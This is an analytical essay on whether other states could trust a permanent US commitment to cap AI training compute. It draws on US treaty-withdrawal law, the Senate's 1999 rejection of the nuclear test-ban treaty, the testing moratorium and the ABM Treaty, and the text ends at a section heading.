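# Whether rivals can rely on American commitments to limit AI

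## How the United States makes and ends international commitments

Governments have limited dangerous technologies by making promises to one another. The United States has made such promises about nuclear tests, missile defences and chemical and biological weapons, and in the past few years researchers have proposed one about artificial intelligence (AI). A common proposal is to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, under an agreement that includes both China and the United States. The cap would do little good if it lapsed after one election, so it would have to outlast many presidents and Congresses, some of them hostile to it. If the United States promised to limit AI permanently, what would a rival, especially China, be relying on?

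A promise is a credible commitment if the other side expects its maker to keep it, either because keeping it will still be in the maker's interest when the time comes or because breaking it will be hard. Many promises are not credible because of what social scientists call the commitment problem, which arises when it is rational to make a promise but irrational to keep it later. Suppose that the United States and China each prefer joint restraint to a race, and they sign an agreement that limits computing power. Five years later, an American laboratory finds a method that would put the country far ahead if it exceeded the limit. The United States has already benefited from China's past restraint, so a president who considers only the future may decide that breaking the agreement offers more than keeping it. Chinese officials can foresee this when the agreement is ready to sign. They may refuse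 to sign, or sign and secretly prepare to break the agreement first, and either response leaves both countries worse off than if the United States had been able to bind itself.

Let V be the value to the United States of continued mutual restraint, T the gain from breaking its promise, and C the harm from breaking it (retaliation, lost reputation, legal and political trouble at home). At any date, the United States does better to keep the promise if V + C is at least T. All three can change, and a rival needs the inequality to hold at every later date as well as at signing. Law mainly affects C. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that C would be modest. In this view, unless the parties build hardware that lets each of them halt the others' computing, a great power would face few material constraints and would comply mainly to protect its reputation.

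A rival therefore has to judge whether Washington will make the promise at all, whether the government that made it will keep it, and whether later governments will. A permanent pledge depends mostly on the last of these, because a risk that looks small for one government becomes large over forty years. If a promise had a 95 per cent chance of surviving each four-year term, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten terms; at 90 per cent a term, the chance would be about 35 per cent. These per-term figures are invented, and real terms are not independent of one another, since a pledge that five presidents have kept may well be safer with the sixth.

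### The legal forms, from strongest to weakest

American presidents can make international commitments in several ways, which differ in who must agree at the start and who can withdraw later. The Congressional Research Service's 2018 study *Withdrawal from International Agreements* covers the first four forms below. The last and weakest form, an executive order, is a domestic instrument that presidents can use to carry out a promise made abroad.

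| Form | Who must agree | Who can end it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators present (67 if all 100 attend) | In practice, the president alone | After the treaty's notice period, often three or six months |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and ordinary majorities of both houses of Congress | Usually the president alone, though scholars dispute some cases; Congress has also ordered exits | After the agreement's notice period; laws that carry it out can remain in force |
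| Sole executive agreement | The president | Any later president | After the agreement's notice period, if it has one |
| Political commitment | The president | Any later president | At once |
| Executive order | The president | Any later president, by a new order | At once |

The ranking reflects American politics more than international law. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors whose Restatements summarise American law, notes in a draft chapter of 2026 that Article II treaties and executive agreements have the same status internationally. Under international law, China could hold the United States to a sole executive agreement as firmly as to a treaty approved by 67 senators. But the Senate vote gives a rival evidence about whether the commitment will last. Neither party has come near 67 seats in recent decades, so a treaty that passes has support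 in both, and a rival may reasonably infer that the next president's party will not be set on leaving it. The drawback of requiring so many votes is that 34 senators can block a treaty.

Congressional-executive agreements avoid that hurdle. All 16 comprehensive free trade agreements that the United States entered into between 1985 and 2020 took this form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025). For all but one, Congress used a "fast-track" law under which both houses voted on the implementing bill without amendment or filibuster. The last such law expired in July 2021 and covered only trade, so an AI agreement would need its own route through Congress.

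Under this form, Congress usually passes a statute to carry out the agreement at home, and a president who ends the agreement cannot repeal the statute. The law professor Curtis Bradley makes this point in The Volokh Conspiracy's *New Book on Historical Gloss and Foreign Affairs, Part III*, but notes that Congress sometimes makes the statute conditional on the agreement, so that both end together. A rival might value a lasting statute more than the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. For example, an unconditional federal law against AI training runs above the ceiling would still bind American companies after a president had left the agreement. If a treaty were carried out at home only through executive orders, no such law would remain.

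Sole executive agreements rest on the powers the Constitution gives the president alone, whose limits the courts have never precisely defined. The Supreme Court has upheld such agreements for settling claims against foreign governments. The State Department has recently relied on the president's powers alone for a security agreement with Ukraine and for agreements on the legal status of American forces in Ecuador and Paraguay, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). Congress, however, holds the power to regulate foreign commerce, and the Congressional Research Service doubts that a president could make a trade agreement this way. A ceiling on AI training would restrict what private firms may build and sell, so a president who tried to impose it through a sole executive agreement would probably face a similar objection.

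Political commitments are joint statements, memoranda and understandings that the parties do not intend to be legally binding. A party can drop one at any time without breaking international law, although other governments may penalize it in other ways. *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* (Nixon 2026) quotes Bradley and two other scholars, who observed that most of the consequential agreements of the three presidential administrations before they wrote were nonbinding. The State Department classifies a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI as a political commitment.

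The United States now makes only a small share of its international agreements as treaties approved by the Senate. In the first 50 years under the Constitution, the federal government concluded 60 Article II treaties and 27 executive agreements, a term that covers every binding agreement made outside the treaty clause. Between 1939 and 1989, according to a State Department count cited by the American Law Institute, it concluded 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements, which made up about 94 per cent of the total. Presidents have turned to the Senate even less often since. One study of agreements made from 1946 to 1972 found that only 5.5 per cent rested on the president's own powers alone, while 88.3 per cent had at least some basis in a statute. These counts give a postal convention the same weight as an alliance, so they show little about how the United States makes its most serious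 commitments, but they do show that a president who wants to avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote has many precedents.

### What Congress learns about these promises

Congress responded to the growth of executive agreements mostly by requiring the executive branch to disclose them. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 obliged the State Department to send Congress every binding agreement that had not gone to the Senate, within 60 days of its entry into force. Since amendments took effect in September 2023, the department must report each month on agreements that officials have finalised and on those that have taken effect, and must explain the legal authority for each. The amendments also extended the duty to some nonbinding instruments for the first time. It covers those likely to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, and any that the chair or senior minority member of either foreign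 affairs committee asks about in writing. The department must publish most of the texts within 120 days.

Compliance has been inconsistent. In *International Commitments* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined 311 agreements and instruments that the department reported between October 2023 and March 2025. It found that nearly a third had reached Congress late, by an average of 2.3 monthly reporting cycles. Congress learned of one November 2024 agreement almost five months after it was concluded. The department also missed the 120-day publication deadline about half the time. Duncan Hollis, a law professor whom Nixon quotes, thinks compliance has worsened since.

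The statute also has gaps. It exempts nonbinding instruments that the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies make under their own authorities. The Pentagon identified more than 6,000 nonbinding agreements when Bradley and his colleagues sued for records. Oral binding agreements must be put in writing, but the Congressional Research Service can find no explicit rule requiring this for nonbinding ones, so a spoken understanding between two leaders at a summit would apparently not have to be written down.

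Late reporting matters little to a rival government, which has its own copy of the text. The larger problem is that reporting an agreement to Congress does not secure its consent. A senator who reads about a deal in a monthly bulletin has not voted for it, has no stake in defending it, and can denounce it as readily as anyone else when the next administration wants to leave.

### Who in Washington decides to leave

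The Constitution sets out how to make treaties but not how to end them. In the nineteenth century, presidents generally sought approval from Congress or the Senate before terminating one. That practice weakened early in the twentieth century, and from Franklin Roosevelt's presidency onward presidents normally acted alone. Few people objected until 1978, when President Jimmy Carter announced the end of a mutual defence treaty with Taiwan as part of recognising the government in Beijing. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued.

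The members of Congress who sued President Carter over ending the defence treaty with Taiwan lost in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), but the Court did not decide whether he had the right to end it. It ordered the complaint dismissed without hearing argument, and no single reason commanded a majority. William Rehnquist and three other justices considered the dispute a political question for the elected branches to settle. Lewis Powell rejected that view. According to an encyclopedia entry on the case, he thought the suit premature because the president and Congress had not reached an impasse. Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result but gave no reasons. Two justices wanted a full hearing, and William Brennan would have upheld the appeals court's ruling for Carter. The treaty ended on schedule, to Beijing's benefit, and presidents have since terminated dozens of others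 on their own.

In the Restatement (Fourth) of American foreign relations law, the American Law Institute's *Authority to Suspend, Terminate, or Withdraw from Treaties* concludes from that record that "according to established practice" the president may withdraw the United States from a treaty, on the treaty's own terms or on grounds that international law recognises. An obvious objection is that if making a treaty requires two-thirds of the Senate, ending it should too, much as only a new statute can repeal an old one. The Restatement replies that some presidential acts are not symmetrical in this way (the Senate must confirm senior officials, yet presidents have wide power to dismiss them) and that a president may have to respond quickly when another party cheats. Koh, in the *Yale Law Journal*, defends a version of the objection that he calls a "mirror principle", by which leaving an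 agreement would require a degree of legislative approval matched to what entering it required. His argument has force as constitutional theory, but practice has gone the other way for most of a century, and a foreign ministry planning for the worst should assume that the president alone can withdraw the United States.

The law on ending congressional-executive agreements is slightly less settled. Some scholars argue that when Congress has approved a finished text, especially on trade, it must also approve withdrawal. Bradley (2018) doubts this, and observes that Congress appears to have accepted in its own trade legislation that presidents may invoke withdrawal clauses on their own. Congress can also force an exit that the president opposes, so a rival would have to watch both branches. In 1986 Congress overrode President Reagan's veto to order the end of an air services agreement with South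 Africa, and his administration complied.

Congress or the Senate might be able to bar a president in advance from leaving a treaty. The Restatement leaves room for this, and Bradley, who helped draft it, thinks that a statute or a condition attached to the Senate's consent should bind the president. Justice Department lawyers have argued the opposite in recent years. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question, so statutes meant to stop a president from leaving a treaty remain legally untested. Powell's opinion suggests that a court might step in if a president defied such a limit and Congress formally objected.

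Even a win in an American court might not help the rival much. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main code on how treaties begin and end, other states may treat a withdrawal notice signed by a head of state as that state's act. The Congressional Research Service concludes that a presidential notice that met the treaty's exit terms would withdraw the United States under international law, and that the domestic separation of powers may not matter under that law.

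### What "unlimited duration" means

The United Nations lists 118 parties to the Vienna Convention, and the United States is not one of them. It signed on 24 April 1970, and President Nixon asked for the Senate's consent the following year, in a message printed in the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971), but the Senate never consented. American officials still regard the Convention's rules on withdrawal as broadly in line with accepted international law, so it remains the best guide to what the United States would claim the right to do.

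Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties agree. Arms-control treaties usually include a supreme-interests clause, which lets a party withdraw, after giving notice, if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests.

The "extraordinary events" clause dates from the 1963 Moscow negotiations on a partial ban on nuclear tests. George Bunn and Roland Timerbaev, who later helped to negotiate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), describe in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005) a British and American draft that listed specific grounds for leaving. These included a violation by another party and nuclear explosions by a state outside the treaty, which everyone understood to mean China.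 The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a general right to withdraw based on sovereignty, with no wording that hinted at China, and "extraordinary events" was the compromise. The American negotiators had a domestic reason for insisting on an exit, since senators might have refused consent to a treaty that bound the United States while China tested. An AI treaty would face the same pressure, because the more firmly it bound the United States, the harder it would be to find 67 senators to support it.

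Under the treaties' wording, the withdrawing party itself decides whether the events were extraordinary. Some lawyers insist that it must decide in good faith, but the treaties do not set up a tribunal to check. The NPT comes closest, because a departing state must send its reasons to the United Nations Security Council three months ahead. North Korea invoked the NPT's withdrawal clause in 2003. Bunn and Timerbaev regard its stated grounds, an American and South Korean military exercise and the alleged bias of inspectors, as plainly inadequate. The Council took no action to keep it in the treaty, largely because China would not agree to any.

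A treaty of unlimited duration has no expiry date, but it can still allow its parties to leave. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which the United States left in 2002, included both terms in the same article. The American Society of International Law's *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty* explains that the treaty would last without limit, but either party could leave on six months' notice if it judged its supreme interests to be in jeopardy.

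Negotiators could try leaving out the exit clause. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a state may withdraw from a treaty with no exit clause only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and it must give twelve months' notice. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, traces the rule to a disagreement among the lawyers who drafted it. One of them, Humphrey Waldock, had proposed a list of treaties that should continue indefinitely, including disarmament treaties. The final rule omits the list, and the "nature" of a treaty remains open to argument. A treaty limiting AI resembles a disarmament treaty, which counts against any implied right to leave, but it also restrains a fast-moving commercial industry, and Waldock classed commercial treaties among those that a state may leave. US practice gives a rival little reassurance. Helfer notes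 that the United States purported to withdraw, with immediate effect, from a protocol on consular disputes that had no exit clause.

Article 62 also allows a state to leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. Russia relied partly on this article when it suspended New START, a treaty limiting strategic nuclear weapons, and the United States called the suspension illegal. For AI, Finke thinks the most likely trigger is a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced systems than the members have. An American administration that wanted to leave could easily argue that this had happened.

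The notice period is therefore the main thing a rival can count on. Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long and members need time to respond if an outsider starts to build. That is shorter than usual, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in a data set that Finke cites. It also favours the United States, whose lead over China Finke puts at around seven months. If the United States gave notice with that lead intact, it would be free to train larger systems before China could catch up, so China would have reason to ask for a year or more. A longer notice period also gives diplomats more time to negotiate. After North Korea first gave notice under the NPT, in 1993, talks with the United States persuaded it to take the notice back one day before it would have taken effect.

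## The nuclear test-ban treaty the Senate rejected in 1999

Exit clauses and notice periods protect a rival only once a treaty is in force, and some treaties that presidents sign never take effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) forbids every nuclear explosion, military or civilian. President Bill Clinton was the first leader to sign it, in September 1996, but the Senate rejected it three years later. The United States has still not exploded a nuclear device since 1992. A rival government would therefore have been right so far to expect American testing to stay suspended, but wrong to take Clinton's signature to mean that a binding treaty would follow.

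### Two years in committee, twelve days to a vote

Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, would not take it up until the committee had voted on amendments to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and on the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, neither of which Clinton had submitted. The stalemate lasted until July 1999, when all 45 Democratic senators wrote to Helms asking for hearings, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*. Helms refused, and one of the 45, Byron Dorgan, then threatened to hold up the Senate's other business until the treaty reached the floor.

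Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona and James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, had meanwhile spent August and September lobbying uncommitted Republicans to oppose the treaty. Daryl Kimball, who ran a coalition of groups that supported it, describes the lobbying in the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*. By Kyl's account, the opponents had 34 senators by 14 September, enough to block the treaty. The Democrats did not know this when Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, offered them a quick vote at the end of the month. They accepted, partly because they feared that the treaty would otherwise wait until the middle of 2001 or later.

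Under the agreement of 1 October, the Senate would bypass the committee, debate for 18 hours and vote as early as 12 October. Each party could offer only one amendment, so the administration had little room to win over doubters by attaching conditions. The White House pointed out that an earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles had received 23 days of committee hearings and nine days of floor debate.

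Within days the Democrats knew they would lose and tried to postpone the vote. Sixty-two senators signed a letter in favour of delay. But the Senate had fixed the date by unanimous consent, so a single senator could block a change, and a small group of conservatives objected. Lott had also asked Clinton to promise not to bring the treaty back during his presidency, and Clinton refused. On 13 October, 48 senators voted for the treaty, 51 voted against and one voted "present", leaving it 19 votes short of the two-thirds it needed. Four Republicans joined 44 Democrats in favour. The Senate had not defeated a security treaty since it rejected the Treaty of Versailles nearly 80 years earlier.

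Foreign governments could have done little to change the outcome. The leaders of Britain, France and Germany appealed to the Senate in the *New York Times* on 8 October, but the treaty failed to win even a simple majority. A president's signature shows that the president wants a treaty, but Senate approval can depend on who chairs a committee, how much time the majority leader allows and whether a few senators will agree to wait.

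### What the opponents objected to

Opponents argued that other countries could cheat with tests too small to detect, and that American warheads would become unreliable if nobody tested them.

Clinton conceded that very small tests were hard to detect, but said the treaty would give the United States 321 monitoring stations around the world and the right to ask for an inspection at a suspicious site. But Paul Robinson, who directed Sandia, one of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, testified that explosions of less than a kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) could be useful for some weapon designs, and that monitors would probably never be able to identify them as nuclear tests. Kimball answered that a test below a few hundred tons could not show whether a two-stage thermonuclear weapon worked, so a country that cheated would gain little from one. Both men accepted that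 some tests would escape notice, but they disagreed about whether those tests would matter. Negotiators of a ceiling on AI training would have to settle the same question about training runs small enough to hide.

The two sides cited figures on reliability that seem to conflict. Kyl (1999), in *The Real Story*, wrote that a third of the weapon designs fielded since 1958 had needed tests to fix problems after deployment, and that in three-quarters of those cases only testing had revealed the problem. Kimball cited a 1996 study by the three laboratories, which counted some 830 defects found in stockpiled weapons between 1958 and 1993, less than 1 per cent of them uncovered by nuclear tests. Both can be true, because Kyl counted designs, including some that had never worked properly, while the laboratories counted individual defects. The laboratories' count is more useful for a country that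 means to keep old, proven warheads. Almost all the defects found by testing were in weapons that entered the stockpile before 1970 and had since left it.

The laboratory directors' testimony still hurt the treaty. They told senators that the country was entering "uncharted waters" and that nobody could guarantee success without tests. The next day they issued a joint statement saying they were confident of maintaining the arsenal if the government fully funded the programme for doing so. Many senators remembered the missing guarantee, which mattered more because the treaty was permanent. Schlesinger particularly disliked a permanent ban on all tests. American negotiators had earlier wanted a clause allowing an easy exit after ten years, but they dropped it because other governments strongly opposed it.

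Yet the treaty was less permanent than its critics suggested. It contained a supreme-interests clause, and the resolution before the Senate included six "safeguards" that Clinton had promised in 1995. Under one, the president would be prepared to withdraw if the secretaries of defence and energy could no longer certify a warhead type they considered critical. Another required the country to keep the ability to resume testing. These promises might have alarmed a rival, since the United States was announcing in advance why it might leave. The safeguards still did not win over enough Republicans for the treaty to pass.

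Kyl insisted that opponents had never appealed to party loyalty and that senators had rejected the treaty because it was bad for national security. Bob Smith of New Hampshire, who also voted against it, was more candid on the Senate floor. He warned that postponing the vote would let the White House claim to have saved the treaty, and that there was "no conservative victory in that". The vote came months after Clinton's impeachment trial, and all but four Republicans voted against the treaty. Some sincerely doubted its substance, but many of them had also asked for more time and then voted no when they did not get it.

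Evidence since 1999 supports the treaty's backers more strongly on the arsenal's reliability than on the detection of tests. Schlesinger predicted that confidence in the arsenal would inevitably decline without tests. In May 2026 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, told a Senate committee that the laboratory leaders and the commander of American strategic forces had again certified the stockpile as reliable, according to *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing* by TASS, Russia's state news agency. Monitoring has also improved, with over 90 per cent of a planned 337 facilities now operating, according to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, claims that they can detect even a relatively small weapons test anywhere. Governments still argue about the very smallest explosions, and the United States has accused China of hiding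 one.

### Why 44 states must ratify

The treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. NTI, an American group that works on nuclear threats, describes them as the countries that had nuclear research or power reactors in 1996. The aim was to include every state that might be able to build a bomb, but the rule gives each of the 44 a veto. By August 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it (Gungor, 2026, *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*). Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification.

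The Senate's vote changed the choices of other governments. Ten days before it, India's national security adviser had said that a consensus on the treaty was building in his country. After the vote, India's decision on ratification no longer affected whether the treaty took force, and much of the pressure on India and Pakistan disappeared, as the Arms Control Association's *Russia, China, U.S. Allies Condemn Senate Defeat of Treaty* observed. The Indian analyst Brahma Chellaney was pleased and said that "India can just relax now" (quoted in Cirincione 1999).

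China's foreign ministry said the day after the vote that it deeply regretted the result, that Beijing would keep to the testing moratorium it had observed since 1996, and that it would intensify its efforts to ratify. In November 1999 the ministry's head of arms control, Sha Zukang, said the government was urging the National People's Congress, China's legislature, to ratify quickly, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia, China Continue to Support CTBT* (1999). The legislature has still not done so. The Communist Party controls it, so the delay is presumably the leadership's choice. The American vote gave Beijing a good reason to wait, but it may not have been the only reason. China had not ratified in the three years before the vote, and its nuclear weapons establishment had long opposed the treaty.

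Russia ratified the treaty without the United States in June 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023. Kommersant describes the withdrawal as an attempt to match the status of the United States, whose government had said during Trump's first term that it would not seek ratification. Russia also said it would not test if the United States refrained too, according to El Comercio's *Rusia advierte contra la reanudación de pruebas nucleares en el mundo*. Russia was at war in Ukraine at the time, so parity was probably not its only motive. But it had waited 23 years for the United States to follow, and Chinese officials deciding whether to ratify an AI treaty before the Senate votes would have that example in mind.

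The American signature still has some legal force. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. Lott claimed that the Senate's vote had released the United States from this duty, but Madeleine Albright, Clinton's secretary of state, wrote to foreign leaders that the country would continue to honour it. The president has long decided such questions, as Kimball notes, so even this weaker obligation depends on who holds the office.

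### A moratorium without a treaty

The United States held its last nuclear explosive test on 23 September 1992. That year Congress passed the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment, which suspended testing for nine months, and President George H. W. Bush signed it. Before the government extended the pause, the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered 15 more tests over four years to make three types of warhead safer. The Defense Department, the Navy and the Air Force rejected the upgrades as a poor investment. Hours after the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, President Clinton announced that the moratorium would continue.

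Later opponents of the treaty also supported the moratorium. In 2002 a Defense Department official said that George W. Bush's administration opposed ratification but would continue not to test, according to a law journal article by Nagan and Slemmens. John McCain, who had voted against the treaty, promised during his 2008 presidential campaign to continue the moratorium, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009). Barack Obama, who won that election, said in 2009 that he would pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but the United States still has not ratified the treaty. Trump's first administration discussed a test in 2020 but did not hold one.

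One reason for this restraint is that the United States found another way to maintain its weapons. Its "stockpile stewardship" programme, which cost $4.5 billion in 1999, takes sample warheads apart to look for decay, replaces ageing components and studies the physics with computers and laboratory experiments. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the programme, carries out more than a thousand non-explosive tests a year.

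A general return to testing would probably help other countries more than the United States. The United States has carried out 1,030 of the world's 2,056 nuclear tests, according to American figures reported by TASS, so it has the most data from past explosions. Specialists cited in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) said that other countries would test if the United States did and would use the chance to catch up.

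In terms of the inequality in the previous section, the value of mutual restraint to the United States (V) is high and its gain from testing (T) is low, so it has kept the moratorium even though the penalty for ending it (C) may be modest. This is good evidence that American restraint can outlast changes of party when it suits American interests. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the United States would learn little that it needs to know from another nuclear test, but might gain a new military or commercial advantage from a larger training run. An AI limit would be more like the test moratorium if the United States came to believe that larger systems were too dangerous to be worth building, or that it would keep its lead only if everyone stopped.

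### Trump's order to test "on an equal basis"

On 29 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. Lewis and Stein (2025) noted in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, tests nuclear weapons. Some listeners thought Trump meant nuclear explosions, while others thought he meant tests of the missiles that carry warheads. Statements by the vice-president and the defence secretary did not clarify which he meant. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, replied that Moscow would resume tests only if Washington did so first (AP, *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning*, 2026).

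In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, made the accusation against China more specific, saying in Geneva that China had held a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and concealed it by "decoupling", which means muffling an explosion so that little of its force reaches the surrounding rock. The treaty's monitoring organisation said it had detected no explosion that day, and American intelligence agencies disagreed among themselves, according to Sama News' *ترامب يدرس استئناف التجارب النووية الأمريكية*, which relayed a *New York Times* report. If the treaty were in force, the United States could request an inspection of the site, one of the best ways to check for a secret test. The Senate gave up that option by rejecting the treaty, which it did partly because senators doubted that cheating could be detected.

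Mediafax's *SUA evaluează reluarea testelor nucleare. Ce spune oficialul Departamentului de Stat* reported that DiNanno also told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that not testing would put the United States at an intolerable disadvantage, but that the government had not decided what form any tests would take. In May, Wright said that he saw no technical need for an explosive test, but that the president might want one for "other reasons". Brandon Williams, who heads the NNSA, opposes a return to testing and has said that the decision belongs to the president. Trump could end the moratorium without notice.

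By mid-November 2026 the United States had still not held an explosive nuclear test. On 30 September the National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear blasts (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) connected the experiment to the suspicions about China. Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to international organisations in Vienna, nevertheless said that a return to testing could not be ruled out and that Moscow would respond in kind to an American test, according to Vedomosti's *Постпред России пригрозил ответом в случае возобновления ядерных испытаний в США* (2026). A few days earlier the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had said that Trump planned to discuss nuclear weapons with the leaders of Russia and China at a summit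 in Shenzhen.

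## The 2002 withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The test-ban treaty never took effect, so no president has had to decide whether to leave it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (ABM Treaty) took effect in 1972, after the Senate approved it, and six presidents kept it in force. George W. Bush then withdrew the United States from it in 2002 without claiming that Russia had broken it.

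### What the treaty limited

An anti-ballistic missile is an interceptor that destroys an attacking missile in flight. Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. In it, each country promised not to defend its whole territory with such weapons. Each could protect two areas, its capital and one field of long-range missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors in each area. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area. The Soviet Union chose Moscow. The United States chose a site in North Dakota but dismantled its system within a few months of deploying it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2002).

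The treaty limited defences on the reasoning that a defence able to stop some missiles would lead the other side to build more of them. To use invented numbers, suppose a country believes it must be able to land 200 warheads on its rival to deter an attack, and expects 300 to survive if the rival strikes first. If the rival deploys interceptors that can stop 150, only 150 would get through. The country then needs at least 50 more surviving warheads to feel safe again, and building them gives the rival a reason to buy more interceptors. The two governments wrote this reasoning into the preamble, which describes limits on defences as "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the treaty with helping to make later cuts in both arsenals possible.

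Article V banned the development and testing, as well as the deployment, of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Joseph Biden, then a senator, and John Ritch, a Senate committee official, explain in *The Treaty Power* that this mattered because a country that had tested a system successfully might be able to deploy it nationwide quickly, and perhaps secretly. A cap on AI training would rest on similar reasoning, since a company can copy a finished model and put it to use much faster than a rival can train its own.

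The Senate consented to ratification on 3 August 1972, and the treaty entered into force two months later. Article XV made it "of unlimited duration" but let either party withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events related to the subject matter of this Treaty" had jeopardized its supreme interests. The withdrawing party had to give six months' notice and name those events.

The treaty also gave the parties ways to adapt it without leaving. Either could propose amendments, a joint commission would consider changes in the strategic situation, and the two governments would review the treaty every five years. At the first review, in 1977, they agreed that it had worked well and needed no amendment, according to the State Department's narrative on the treaty. By then the United States had questioned some Soviet activities, and each time the Soviet Union had either stopped the activity or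 given an explanation that eased American concerns.

### The attempt to reinterpret it

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced he wanted a defence that would make nuclear weapons obsolete. His Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", included plans for weapons in space, which Article V prohibited. In October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty did not forbid the development and testing of systems using new technologies. The argument came from Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, and its supporters called it the "broad interpretation".

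Supporters of the broad reading relied on two passages. Article II describes an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars, which was the technology of 1972. A supplementary text, Agreed Statement D, dealt with future systems that used "other physical principles", such as lasers. *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987), which favoured the broad reading, argued that Statement D would be superfluous if the main articles already covered future systems. On this view, the articles restricted only the old technology, and both countries could develop and test the new technology anywhere.

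On the traditional reading, Statement D had the narrower purpose of settling how to treat new types of fixed, land-based defences, because the treaty allowed some fixed defences on land. In April 1972 the Soviet delegation agreed that neither side could deploy these new types without amending the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Interpreting the ABM Treaty*. Article V dealt separately with weapons in space, and the Soviet side had accepted its restrictions by September 1971.

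Senator Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat influential on defence, studied the classified negotiating papers and the Senate's 1972 hearings, and concluded in 1987 that neither supported the broad interpretation. He accused Sofaer of repeatedly misrepresenting what Nixon's officials and senators had said, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy* reported. Sofaer blamed the errors in his account of the hearings on young lawyers on his staff. Nixon said in April 1988 that his administration had presented the narrow interpretation to the Senate.

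As the factual case weakened, the administration relied more on a legal one. It claimed that an earlier administration's explanation of a treaty to the Senate bound a president only if the Senate had generally understood it, clearly intended it and relied on it when consenting. Biden and Ritch object that nobody could prove all this about a body of 100 people, especially on points that no senator had disputed. The provisions that everyone agreed on in 1972 would then have been the easiest to reinterpret. An AI treaty could have the same weakness. The meaning of a word such as "training" might seem obvious at signing, but a later administration could claim that it didn't cover a new way of improving models.

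Sofaer also argued that the United States might be bound by a stricter version of a treaty than the one Moscow had accepted. That could happen in principle, but he never produced a real example, and in this case the Soviet government still accepted the strict reading. The chief of its general staff called the new American reading a "deliberate deceit".

Congress blocked the broad interpretation by statute. An amendment by Nunn and Carl Levin to a defence bill barred any test that only the broad reading would have allowed. In May 1988, when the Senate approved the treaty on intermediate-range missiles (which the United States left in 2019), it voted 72 to 27 to attach a condition. The condition required the United States to interpret that treaty as the president and the Senate had understood it at the time of consent. A president who wanted a different meaning would need a new Senate vote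 or a statute. The condition formally covered only that treaty, but its supporters cited the Constitution in the text so that the principle would apply to all treaties. Reagan replied that a condition in a Senate resolution could not alter the constitutional division of powers. Biden sponsored the condition, so he was not a neutral observer, but the votes show that many in Reagan's own party opposed him on the question.

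This episode is good evidence for American reliability. A popular president wanted to escape a limit by redefining it, and Congress stopped him. The Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Threatens to Delay Nuclear Weapons Treaty* noted that his administration had kept to the traditional reading in practice even before that. But Congress had protected only the treaty's meaning. Biden and Ritch accepted that the United States could still leave openly, through Article XV, if national security required it. They also noted that George H. W. Bush had promised as a candidate to pursue a strategic defence, which would have meant abandoning the treaty.

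### Notice on 13 December 2001

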